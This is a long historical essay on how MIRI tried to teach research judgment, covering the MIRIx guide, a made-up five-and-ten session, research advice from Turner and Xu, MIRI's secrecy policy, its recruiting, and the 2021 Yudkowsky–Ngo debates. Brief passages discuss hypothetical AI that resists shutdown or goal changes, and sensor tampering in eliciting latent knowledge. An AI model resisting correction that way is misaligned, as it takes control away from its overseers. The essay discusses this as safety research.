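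Its procedure has four steps, which people can follow alone or in a group. They start by writing a list of questions, mostly about things that confuse them or that they don't know how to do. Anyone who can't think of a question should announce, "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem", and start explaining the solution. They will soon get stuck, which gives them a question to write down.

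Next they pick the question that feels most interesting. MIRI gives no other criterion.

The third step is to clarify what they want to know and what they think might be possible. A person working alone can write down everything that might be relevant, without worrying yet whether the claims are true or the questions make sense. Then they rework each item until it is precise enough to be definitely true or false.

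The fourth step is to keep moving from loose statements towards rigorous ones and looking for the simplest case that is still confusing. People should notice when their curiosity fades and not continue just for completeness. They should also let themselves get sidetracked, even by mathematics that seems irrelevant, because it makes them more capable and may turn out to matter. If they arrive at a result, or just a precise mathematical question, they should write it up properly, since this often improves their own understanding. The team says much of MIRI's progress happened roughly this way.

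MIRI saw nothing wrong with reading papers for an overview of the field, and expected people to go back to the literature whenever their questions required it. But it advised groups to spend fewer than half of their meetings on existing material, and ideally fewer than a third. It also advised each person to build up a picture of what they would need to know how to do to solve the whole problem. Their first five ideas would probably be wrong, and MIRI suggested trying to make them work anyway to find out what goes wrong.

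### Two people talking

MIRI's staff had found that their conversations went better when they were mainly between two people. Others could be in the room, but in any five minutes one person, whom MIRI called the transmitter, should be trying to convey something, and one other person, the receiver, should be trying to understand it. The transmitter can then fit the explanation to a single listener, which usually makes it better than one that four or five people can all follow.

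The transmitter might have a question, a chain of reasoning, or some background the receiver needs to continue. The idea is often only half formed. Transmitters may say false things as long as they stay in touch with the intuition behind them, and it can help to start by announcing that everything they are about to say is wrong. They can also refuse a question they don't want to think about yet.

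The receiver can repeat the idea in different words so that the transmitter can check which parts came across. Writing it on the whiteboard as formally as possible can expose a gap that neither person had noticed. Because people easily mistake an unfamiliar idea for a familiar one, MIRI tells receivers to find at least two interpretations and ask a question that distinguishes them. It also tells them to say what would follow if the idea were right. This encourages the transmitter, tests whether the receiver has understood, and sometimes leads to a conclusion so absurd that both go back to look for the mistake.

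The receiver should hold back criticism until the proposal is firm and seems to make sense. Before then, even if the transmitter's words contain a fatal flaw, the receiver should assume there is something interesting behind them and help to find it. Afterwards, the receiver can freely look for ways to make the proposal fail, and the fault-finding procedure in the first summer programme's outline of skills would fit this stage. If nobody has any ideas, the receiver can play a mischievous Socrates, asking about things that seem basic or defending an absurd position.

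Anyone else in the room watches for places where the two are talking past each other, or where they agree that something makes sense although neither understands it. Listeners should probably do less than 10% of the talking. A listener with a lot to say can take over one of the two roles.

MIRI suggests fitting these conversations into a cycle. Everyone lists questions on a board, people offer to start groups on the topics that excite them, and the groups talk for 45 minutes. Then everyone spends a few minutes reviewing what happened, takes a five- or ten-minute break, adds new questions to the board and starts again. MIRI advises founders to try this with one or two partners before inviting three to six more people. It also recommends electing a president and spending as much on food as a 15% improvement in the group's thinking would be worth. The team called its models of how groups work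 "half-baked" and told readers to take them as true in spirit but false in detail.

Pair research could pass on some tacit knowledge. A receiver who works with an experienced researcher hears her false starts and sees which ideas she drops and which she returns to. In a MIRIx group, though, both people may be beginners.

### An imaginary session

The following session is made up to show how the method could work. It leads to a real puzzle, the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses to introduce the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

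Hannah has written on the board, "What would happen if I did otherwise?" She explains that a program choosing between two actions has to compare their consequences. But if it can read its own code, it may be able to work out which action it will take. To evaluate the other action, it would then have to reason from an assumption it has already found to be false.

Joel, the receiver, thinks she might mean either that the program knows too little about the world to predict the result of the other action, or that there would be a problem even if it knew everything. He asks whether she would still be worried if the world were extremely simple. She would, so they look for the simplest case they can find. The program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill from a table. It cares only about how much money it gets, and it knows all the rules.

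Joel writes *A* for the bill the program takes and *U* for the amount it ends up with. If *A* = 5 then *U* = 5, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = 10. He first tries to compare the actions using probabilities. The chance of getting ten dollars given that the program takes the ten is the chance that both happen, divided by the chance that it takes the ten. If the program already assigns probability 1 to taking the five, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

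Hannah suggests using logic instead. The program will spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if *A* = 5 then *U* = *x*, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This proposal is definite, so Joel can look for flaws in it. Both of them expect the program to take the ten. But Joel notices that in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so if the program never takes the ten, "if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0" is true. He writes down a misleading sentence *S*: if *A* = 5 then *U* = 5, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0.

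| Bill taken | Actual payoff | Payoff according to *S* |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 | $10 | $0 |

The argument that the program will take the five goes as follows.

1. Suppose that *S* has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
2. It then gets five dollars, so the first half of *S* is true. It has not taken the ten, so the second half is true as well.
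3. Therefore, if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. The program knows its own code and the rules, so it can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*.
5. So *S* does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the five.

Every step of the proof is valid, but the program mistakenly treats *S* as information about what the ten-dollar bill is worth. The second half of *S* is true only because the program doesn't take that bill. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof causes the behaviour that makes *S* true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

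A listener who has barely spoken now suggests a repair: the program should try short proofs first, and act on the first one that tells it what both bills are worth. This works on the simple table, where it is very easy to prove that the bills are worth five and ten dollars. But if the world is harder to predict, the honest proof gets longer, while a spurious proof can skip the details of the world and stay short. (Garrabrant's 2015 conjecture about the lengths of proofs was an attempt at the same question.)

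Demski and Garrabrant discuss other repairs. One is to make the program slightly unsure of its own actions, since its hardware might fail. But suppose the program almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may then expect going right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning if it did, and keep going left for that reason alone.

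Another fix is to make the program occasionally try each action, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns the results from experience. This often works, but an action can have different results as a surprise than as a habit. For example, someone might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A single theft that nobody could have predicted might benefit the applicant, but the interviewer won't hire someone who steals habitually.

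People manage to take the ten without any of this. Someone who is certain of taking it might think he would have to be blind to take the five. That prediction is odd but harmless, because he takes the ten anyway. Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because people evidently make decisions in some way that nobody knows how to write down. They do not expect future machines to fail at choosing the larger bill.

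Hannah and Joel followed MIRI's advice, but a pair of beginners might not get past the third step. The fourth requires Löb's theorem. Beginners who had never heard of it wouldn't know to look it up, even though they were free to, and would probably conclude that the program takes the ten and move on. Hannah and Joel's opening question is also easier to recognize as good in hindsight, since MIRI's researchers had been writing about the five-and-ten problem since 2013. A real group might have been just as happy to spend the 45 minutes counting the misleading sentences the program could find.

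### Thinking alone and testing against examples

Alex Turner's *How I do research* (2019) describes an even more independent way of working. Turner was then a doctoral student trying to define "low impact", so that an AI could do a job without large side effects. He would find a problem that seemed important, or a confusing phenomenon that few people had explored, and think about it on his own, ignoring existing work as far as possible. He expected most work in such a young field to be confused, and didn't want it to limit his thinking. He would not recommend this approach for physics or abstract algebra.

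In his boldest example, Turner decided almost immediately, without looking at what philosophers had written, that the idea of responsibility for an outcome has no simple core. He reports that this was the right move, and it may have been, but he was the only one who judged it.

He also describes using concrete examples and simplifying assumptions. When he began thinking about low impact, he imagined an AI that breaks vases. The example helped him get started, but he later decided it was misleading. He came to think that impact depends on changes in someone's ability to get what they want, not on physical changes in the world. For example, a bomb in an empty desert changes the landscape a great deal but leaves hardly anyone worse off.

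Turner and MIRI differ on when to bring in mathematics. MIRI tells receivers to write things down as formally as they can, even while the transmitter is still working out the idea. Turner warns that people who formalize too early turn their own confusion into "useless mathy sludge". Each is probably right some of the time, and it takes research taste to judge which advice applies.

Once he has the outline of a solution, Turner tries to break it, works out why it broke, and starts again rather than patching it. In his experience, good solutions have integrity and compactness, and people develop a feel for this with practice. Like the earlier outline of skills, his account includes no exercise for learning it.

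Mark Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022) describes research differently. Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, and says that most of the advice came out of long conversations with Christiano. He thinks theory is much more like experimental work than like sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives, which is how he thinks many people imagine it. The theorist studies some data, in this case thought experiments and toy examples, forms a hypothesis, tries to refute it and repeats.

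To design an algorithm, Xu first asks what he would want it to do in realistic situations, and then in cases simple enough to work through by hand. He proposes an algorithm that gives the right answers in the simple cases and looks for a case where it fails. In practice he moves back and forth between these activities, and he would start to worry if he spent more than about three days on just one of them.

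His examples come from eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with its sensors. In these examples, two cameras watch a diamond. Each shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. A rule that reports a diamond whenever both cameras show one is bad, because someone might have hacked both. A rule that picks out the part of the AI's model that represents the diamond itself would be good.

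Now suppose that a single hack always affects both cameras, so each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if the hack has happened. In this model "diamond" and "hack" play exactly the same part, so no rule can tell them apart. If the real problem is solvable, the toy model must have left something out, and Xu next asks what that is. A researcher can get this far in an afternoon and learn something definite.

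Xu thinks that over days and weeks, theorists should regularly be able to point to concrete algorithms or examples as progress, and shouldn't settle for a feeling that they understand more. Before starting a calculation, he asks what he hopes to learn from it. He finds unguided exploration seldom very useful, whereas MIRI tells people to allow themselves detours.

A reader of Xu's post objected that this advice would have kept Charles Darwin off the *Beagle*. Darwin spent five years travelling as a naturalist, without working back from any particular goal, and the trip gave him the first hints of natural selection. After realizing that species change, he took about another year and a half to see why. He understood within a few months that breeders change animals by choosing which ones mate, but took roughly another year to see that selection could also happen in nature. By Xu's standard he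 would have looked stuck for most of that time. The example shows that good theoretical work can go a year without visible progress, but not how to tell whether someone in that position is really stuck.

With Xu's method, people get corrected more often than with MIRI's, but it begins after someone has chosen the problem. He takes eliciting latent knowledge as given, and his counterexamples can show that an algorithm fails, but not whether a different problem would have been a better use of his time.

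### When interest is the only guide

MIRI's method ought to make people more independent, because anyone who has practised listing their own questions and defending half-formed ideas is less likely to wait for permission to think. An organizer in Paris had discovered something similar shortly before the guide came out. Halfway through a meetup on a paper about reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, he realized that his guests could not describe the basic set-up. He dropped the paper and asked what they would do if they were the last alignment researcher on Earth and could not recruit anyone else. A teenager who had competed in programming olympiads took the marker and began to work out the probabilities. The organizer remembered the discussion as his most interesting of the year.

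That is good evidence that people think harder about questions that interest them, but those may be the wrong questions. MIRI writes that meaningful progress is much easier "when your own taste drives you forward", though a beginner may not have much taste yet. Beginners who follow the method use their interest to pick a question, to decide when to drop it, and to choose which detours to take. If their interest is a poor guide, they will make all of these choices badly, and the method includes no way to detect the problem.

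After the 2013 workshops, Muehlhauser complained that people who treated the problems as interesting mathematics could produce nothing useful. But in 2019, MIRI told newcomers to be open to mathematical questions that seemed irrelevant.

*Embedded Curiosities*, the last post in the series behind *Embedded Agency*, says that curiosity is not the ultimate reason MIRI's own researchers chose their problems. They chose them because they thought people had the wrong basic concepts for understanding agents, and that it would be bad if the developers of powerful AI still had them. Curiosity still helped, because people who think only about practical impact are tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a conclusion, while curious people are more likely to go back and check their assumptions. The staff were therefore exploring within an agenda they already had reasons for, and a newcomer who copied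 only the exploring would lack those reasons.

Working in a group helps people catch flawed proposals. But the members of a MIRIx group choose topics by what excites them, so if they all have poor judgment about problems, they may just encourage each other. To explain how to build commitment, MIRI's guide compares a group to a martial arts school, where students take on more responsibility as they earn belts. Unlike a martial arts school, though, a new group has no experienced instructor.

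MIRI's answer is that people get quicker feedback if they aim at their own understanding. They can tell by the end of the afternoon whether they have cleared up a confusion, but they have to wait to find out whether anyone values a contribution to the world's knowledge. In the imaginary session, for example, Hannah and Joel began with a vague worry and ended with a short program whose behaviour they could prove. But they would have been just as pleased to clear up a confusion that had nothing to do with AI, so they can't judge from this kind of feedback whether they chose well. A sense of understanding can also be mistaken, which is one reason to have a receiver who asks for precise statements.

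In a discussion on the forum LessWrong that December, several people preferred the compromise of thinking about the problem first and then reading everything others had done on it. One of them suggested then asking what the others had understood that you had not, and how they came to understand it. Another had once spent a month of a college winter break looking for a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem that is famously hard for computers. He didn't find one, but when he later studied the theory properly, he kept recognizing ideas he had already played with.

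People who follow their interests still need a way to correct their mistakes, and they can do this by comparing their attempts with better work. On the five-and-ten problem, for example, a newcomer could design a program to take the ten and then read Demski and Garrabrant to see how it fails. But researchers had solved few problems in agent foundations, so newcomers had little to compare their attempts with.

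Without that, correction can take years. Turner followed his interest from low impact to why capable agents tend to seek power. He proved 281 theorems for his thesis, and a leading machine learning conference gave two of his papers special recognition. In the summer of 2019, a fellow researcher, Daniel Filan, had advised him to draw up a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and stayed with more clearly defined problems, where he enjoyed proving new theorems. In 2022 he wrote that he should have left both topics much earlier, and by 2024 he thought the papers on power had wrongly treated an AI's reward as its goal.

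## Private research and recruitment, 2018 to 2020

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations. Its researchers wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions about how a mind could work. Their most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments. They wanted a method that would produce systems people could understand from the start.

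This work was easier to staff. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI had previously known only one way to speed up its research, which was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician, but that it could now use good engineers too. New hires still needed research taste fairly close to MIRI's, but the match mattered less than before because the new work seemed to "give out its own guideposts". It also offered quick feedback, since a programmer soon finds out whether code passes the compiler's checks, although passing them doesn't show that the code was worth writing.

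### Nondisclosed by default

Soares announced in the same update that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason for keeping research private was that a better understanding of minds might help other people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares compared two kinds of result. The first was like interval arithmetic. Computers normally round their answers, and the errors can build up. In interval arithmetic, a computer instead keeps a lower and an upper bound, so if a number lies between 2 and 3, it gives 1.41 and 1.74 as the bounds on the square root. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should publish results like this as widely as possible. The second kind was like probability theory,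 which was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't recognize a cat in a photograph and someone can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI would find.

Soares also thought privacy helped researchers think. Many people at MIRI reflexively avoided ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone understood that nothing they said would be shared outside. Privacy also spared them from explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who Soares thought would gain little from them. He preferred to wait until MIRI understood its ideas well enough to explain them briefly.

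The rule was looser in practice than it sounds. In a comment that MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) recommended, Soares said that if everyone on a project thought it should obviously be public, it should be made public without bureaucracy.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people. It would also get less feedback from visitors and from scholars elsewhere. He planned to offset some of the first problem through recruitment, but did not expect to make up for any of the lost feedback.

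He did not mention teaching, but the policy made that harder too. People who are learning to choose problems need to see which ones experienced researchers tried and dropped, and why. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a later complaint by an outsider, points out that in some areas nobody outside MIRI knows what it tried or how it went. Yudkowsky had labelled some papers on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) as failures, but the outsider knew of no detailed post-mortems. Newcomers may therefore spend months repeating a failure. The outsider thought they were also keeping quiet about strange ideas because they assumed MIRI had already tried them in secret.

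The policy also ended one of the few scored tests of research judgment at MIRI. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations work, had predicted how much progress it would make in 2018. In MIRI's review of that year, he scored the published work against his predictions, with 1 meaning limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
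| How an agent models a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| Delegating to successors and other agents | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts from working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short of Garrabrant's predictions in three areas and exceeded them in none. He may have been too optimistic, but more of the year's research had also stayed private than he expected, so the scores can't separate the two explanations. Garrabrant was scoring his own team's work, but he recorded his predictions and publicly checked them a year later. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

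### Secrecy between colleagues

Soares hoped that privacy from outsiders would help MIRI's staff talk to each other, since they could share an idea first and worry about publication later. But secrecy had already limited conversation among the staff, according to Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the announcement. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, writes that many of her colleagues were working on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She remembers a rule against asking each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, researchers were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

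A colleague from the same period did not remember any ban on knowing broadly what others were working on. Soares said this account more or less matched his own memory. He said he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she recalled, but that the two of them had regularly misunderstood each other. As he remembered it, several researchers wanted to do some closed research, and everyone then argued at length about how much researchers could keep secret about a project, including who was on it. He told people to come to him if they had trouble. Taylor replied that she had heard the rule at a meeting and complained about it, and that MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

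It is now unclear whether MIRI ever had a formal rule, but everyone agrees that some projects were private even within the organization. Junior researchers who aren't allowed to discuss a project miss the chance to watch someone more experienced choose what to try next. Taylor, who says she did some of her best research at MIRI, describes that work as an extension of interesting conversations into rigorous mathematics, and MIRI's field guide is largely about how to have such conversations.

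### Hiring for a larger team

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers over the next two years. During its 2018 fundraiser it told donors that it had hired two, and by the time it published its review of the year it had hired three. It then forecast a total of six to eight hires by the end of 2019, though it thought nine or ten was still possible.

The number of hires reached eight. MIRI (2019) reported that a ninth hire would start in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. MIRI planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

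Most of the new researchers and people on job trials came through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of free workshops that MIRI ran with CFAR. MIRI's Colm Ó Riain described them as five days long and held about every two months, though MIRI ran eight in each of 2018 and 2019. They covered the risks from AI, CFAR's reasoning techniques, and the work of MIRI and other safety groups. Many people attended more than one, returning to their jobs or studies for some months in between. CFAR's staff thought this gave them time to digest what they had heard.

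One participant from 2018 joined MIRI full time that year and four became interns. About ten others had a good chance of joining within a year, and several went to other safety organisations. But MIRI accepted only people whom Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who helped with recruiting, thought were probably above its technical hiring bar. As with the earlier fellows programmes, it is hard to tell from the hires how much anyone learned.

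MIRI also gave grants to skilled people who needed time to retrain. In 2018, Open Philanthropy provided $150,000 to free people up for three to six months each, and MIRI spent $54,000 of it on two grants that year. One went to Carroll Wainwright, who later became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. By late 2019, the standard grant paid for three months of studying machine learning. That is a good way to learn a subject with textbooks and courses, as Soares had done with mathematics in 2013, but it does not teach people how to choose which problems to work on.

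### Amy's bicycle

The workshops addressed that, at least indirectly. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, said in late 2019 that for about a year she and her colleagues had been teaching AIRCS participants to keep tacit and explicit knowledge separate.

She defined explicit knowledge as claims that people can examine consciously, check piece by piece, and pass on in words. Her example of tacit knowledge was riding a bicycle, which Polanyi had also used. In her version, a cyclist called Amy can't inspect her own movements to find out which ones keep her upright and which are superstition.

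In mathematics, knowledge of which theorems have been proved is explicit, while the sense of which theorems are interesting is tacit. In science, the result of an experiment is explicit, and the sense of which hypotheses are worth testing is tacit. Salamon's last example was a new company with no product yet. Its founders use words mainly to share gut feelings among a few people who know each other well. This works for two to four founders but breaks down with ten, whereas explicit knowledge can spread among any number of people.

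Salamon wanted to prevent two errors. The first was dismissing a gut feeling because one can't defend it, which she thought could be fatal to early research, when a hunch may be all that anyone has. The second was treating a gut feeling as established knowledge and building on it. Her examples included people who just feel that a religion is true, or that the future can't be very strange. To think originally about AI safety, participants had to develop and test their intuitions while remembering that they might be wrong.

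This is good advice about research taste, for teachers as well as students. If Amy can't tell her skill from her superstitions, an experienced researcher may not be able to either, and may pass on both. Amy falls off when she gets it wrong, but a researcher may get no such clear sign. Salamon's distinction doesn't help anyone acquire better hunches, though, and CFAR's attempts to train hunches were more controversial.

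One of these was circling, an exercise in which people sit together and say what they think the others are feeling. CFAR's staff had noticed that many promising people were bad at sensing this, and they thought that research intuitions, too, were often stored in a form that people can't easily put into words. One defender argued that circling gives immediate feedback. You tell someone that he seems defensive, and he answers that he feels righteous. A critic asked why anyone should trust such answers, and whether the skill would carry over outside the exercise. He also asked whether anyone had checked that experienced circlers were in fact better at reading people. The defender agreed that an argument for why a practice ought to work was not enough. (Salamon had named this critic as someone who undervalued gut feelings. He replied that he was a designer and relied on his sense of what looked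 right all the time.)

Other teaching at AIRCS was closer to ordinary philosophy. Participants often became confused about whether it meant anything to call a goal "good". One instructor would point to a nearby tree and ask whether it was strong, which could mean that it was unlikely to fall over or that its molecules held together tightly. A goal can likewise be good by the standards of society, by your present preferences, or by the preferences you would have after more thought. This comparison usually seemed to help, and the instructor thought he might turn it into a class.

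### The summer fellows of 2019

The summer fellows programme was for people closer to mathematics. In 2018 over 170 people applied for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. The fifth programme ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast.

MIRI hoped participants would improve in four areas. Three were understanding one's own mind, noticing gaps in an argument, and knowing the main disagreements about AI. The fourth, which the 2013 workshops had not aimed to improve, was "generative research skill", including the ability to "locate a good question" and "sniff out promising threads". Participants got an overview of CFAR's techniques and of MIRI's view of AI safety, then spent several days working on open questions with MIRI's staff.

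On 22 August everyone had the whole day to write up their ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a public website for research. In *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, Ben Pace (2019) collected the 32 resulting posts, written by about 25 people. A few of them, including Garrabrant and Abram Demski, already worked at MIRI. John Wentworth wrote four posts, one of them connecting markets to logical induction. Others wrote about corrigibility, how suddenly AI might advance, and a situation in the board game Secret Hitler.

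The highest-rated post, Daniel Kokotajlo's "The Commitment Races Problem", argues that clever agents could rush into terrible commitments because they are afraid others will commit first while they think. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. But if both drivers know this, each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done, and they may crash.

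Kokotajlo's post grew partly out of a conversation with Demski. Around December 2018, Demski had turned against treating learning and decision-making as separate problems, as classical decision theory does. He tried to explain why in writing, and also talked to Kokotajlo about it. He thought the post captured "a good chunk of it". This is one of the clearer cases of an experienced MIRI researcher passing on a new view of what mattered in his field, and Demski could check the result by reading the post. It doesn't show whether his new view was right, or how much of the post Kokotajlo would have written anyway.

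The writing day also gave the fellows something that MIRI's private projects lacked, which was criticism from strangers. Kokotajlo's post drew 36 comments.

### "Embedded Agency" as an explanation

MIRI did explain one large part of its thinking in these years. In "Embedded Agency", first published in 2018, Demski and Garrabrant presented the problems of agent foundations as aspects of a single difficulty.

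Unlike a Go program, which is separate from the board it reasons about, a robot is part of the world it reasons about. This causes four kinds of problems. First, there is no clean boundary between the robot and everything else, so it may find itself predicting its own choice, as in the five-and-ten problem. Second, the world is too big for the robot to model in full. Third, the robot has to reason about itself and any improved successor it builds, and decide whether to trust them. Fourth, the robot is made of parts that may work against each other. The 2014 agenda contained many of the same problems, but a reader could easily have taken them for unrelated puzzles.

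Pace was one such reader. He had supported MIRI for years because he found its general arguments about AI sensible, but its papers mostly confused him. Each seemed interesting on its own, but he could not see how they fit together. About a year after "Embedded Agency" came out, he wrote that it had given him his first sense of what guided the technical research. He thought he had wasted most of the time he had previously spent trying to understand that research.

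Pace's experience suggests that MIRI could put some of its research taste into words. Someone who has read "Embedded Agency" can see why MIRI cared about a program that takes the wrong banknote, and can ask whether a new problem arises because the agent is part of its world. That question helps in choosing problems but still leaves many candidates. Pace also reported only that he understood MIRI's choices, which is easier than making good ones.

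Pace's experience also counts in favour of Soares's plan to explain things later. One good explanation helped Pace more than years of papers had, and he said he would not mind if MIRI again explained little for three or four years, until it had made some progress that it could explain well. That delay would be reasonable if the private research succeeded.

### The end of the private programme

At the end of 2019, Soares reported that progress had been slower than he expected but steady. He felt less confused every week. For example, the researchers would notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results yet, but expected some reasonably soon.

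A year later he had changed his mind. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the work and looking for new approaches. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

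This tested the research taste of MIRI's most senior people, and it took more than three years. Soares had felt each week that he was gaining clarity, but that feeling was a poor guide to whether the project would work out. MIRI had advised its local groups to aim at their own understanding, which meant relying on much the same kind of feedback.

The failure was hard to learn from because Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. If the execution was at fault, the original choice might have been a good one, and he and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory. Outsiders could not help to work out the cause because MIRI never published an account of the private research comparable to "Embedded Agency". Its update describes the aims only in general terms and does not explain what the team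 built or where it got stuck.

Work on agent foundations continued, some of it in public. Garrabrant published a new way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how an agent can reason when none of its hypotheses about the world is true. Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI had hired in 2019, began mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, who each soon published their own work.

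In March 2020, because of the pandemic, many of MIRI's staff moved to fairly rural areas, where they lived and worked in small groups. They felt that they got feedback sooner and changed direction more readily, and MIRI counted its retreat from the private research as the biggest change of direction. These were good conditions for learning from colleagues, but only for people already at MIRI. New people had been joining the team mainly through AIRCS workshops. MIRI had planned ten of these for 2020, but the pandemic put them on hold.

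## The written debates of 2021 and the claim that the skill could not be taught

By September 2021, MIRI's most senior researchers no longer had any research they believed in. Yudkowsky called the outlook "incredibly grim" because he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising idea for changing that. He still thought it would help to find exceptional researchers who could bring new approaches. In 2022, a MIRI staff member wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had more time to explain their view of the problem because they were no longer focusing on their own alignment research.

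That autumn they explained it to people who disagreed with them. MIRI set up a chat server on Discord, where a group of researchers argued in writing from September to November. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, which introduces the series, lists among the participants Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute. Soares moderated the first debate and sometimes joined in.

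MIRI published the logs almost as the participants had typed them, with typos and a few confusing sentences fixed, to give a "relatively unfiltered snapshot" of how people in the field argued. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last of the logs and a session in which the main participants would answer questions from the public. Unlike MIRI's papers, the logs included the explanations that failed, which was an advantage for anyone hoping to pick up the judgment of MIRI's senior people.

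### Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty

The first debate, from 5 to 12 September, was between Yudkowsky and Ngo, who had written a report on the risks of advanced AI. (Ngo discusses the report and the debates in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022).) They argued about pivotal acts, actions that would prevent any later AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI capable enough to make such an act possible would be very dangerous by default. It would have to be what he called a consequentialist, a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output".

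Soares tried to convey the idea by comparing a plan to a laser beam that has to hit a small, distant target in all conditions. The laser's designers need mechanisms to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when a mirror gets in the way. Similarly, a plan that reliably produces one particular result in a world full of surprises has to correct for whatever knocks it off course. People who switch the AI off or change its goals interfere with its plan much as fog and mirrors interfere with the beam, but they want the plan to correct for every interference except theirs. Soares understood Yudkowsky to think that this is a very unnatural thing to ask for.

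Yudkowsky had once tried to convey the same difficulty with a single question: why would it be hard to build an AI that believes 222 + 222 = 555? A reader later worked out an answer. A useful AI notices when something surprises it and adjusts whatever caused the mistake, so experience of counting would soon correct the false belief. Its designers would have to protect the belief from this process, and then protect that safeguard from it too. The AI would also look for general rules and check them against each other, and this one sum would conflict with the rest of arithmetic. Yudkowsky thinks that willingness to be corrected is a similar exception in a mind that is good at pursuing goals. The question makes a good exercise because learners have to find the mechanism for themselves, but he set it aside after people objected to the framing.

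Ngo thought the important work might not require such a dangerous machine. He expected AIs to become far better than people at understanding the world, and at narrower pivotal acts such as alignment research, before they became far better at seeking power. He argued that this work needs less agency, by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. In Soares's picture, the target might be close enough to hit without most of the correcting machinery.

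Consequentialism is also hard to point to, even in an animal. Yudkowsky granted that the consequentialist parts of a cat are hard to find by looking for the sections of its brain that carry out searches. He instead considered what changes when the cat fails to catch a mouse. If the failure does not change the visual cortex, the visual cortex is not part of the consequentialist loop.

The failure to communicate is clearest in their second debate, on 14 September, when they discussed recursive self-improvement, Yudkowsky's older idea that an AI could become powerful by repeatedly redesigning itself. Deep learning had since produced powerful systems without it. Ngo followed the advice for receivers in MIRI's field guide and restated Yudkowsky's position in his own words. He took Yudkowsky to mean that the surprise of deep learning did not count strongly against the older idea, and so was no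 good reason to doubt consequentialism either, unless another surprise of that size was likely. Four minutes later Yudkowsky replied that the two ideas were very different to begin with, and that consequentialism was significantly simpler.

Ngo seems to have treated consequentialism as another of Yudkowsky's abstractions, and judged it partly by how the last one had turned out. Yudkowsky considered it more basic than that. Ngo could restate the conclusion but did not share the sense of simplicity behind it, and four minutes of typing was not enough to convey it. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, the remaining disagreement was that Yudkowsky thought both abstractions apply usefully to the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

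Soares later tried to sharpen Ngo's criticism for him, which is also good practice for someone receiving criticism. Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing "shallow cognition" and "deep generality" when they ended their debate on 4 October, and they still disagreed about how much deep generality a pivotal act would need.

### What people took from the debates

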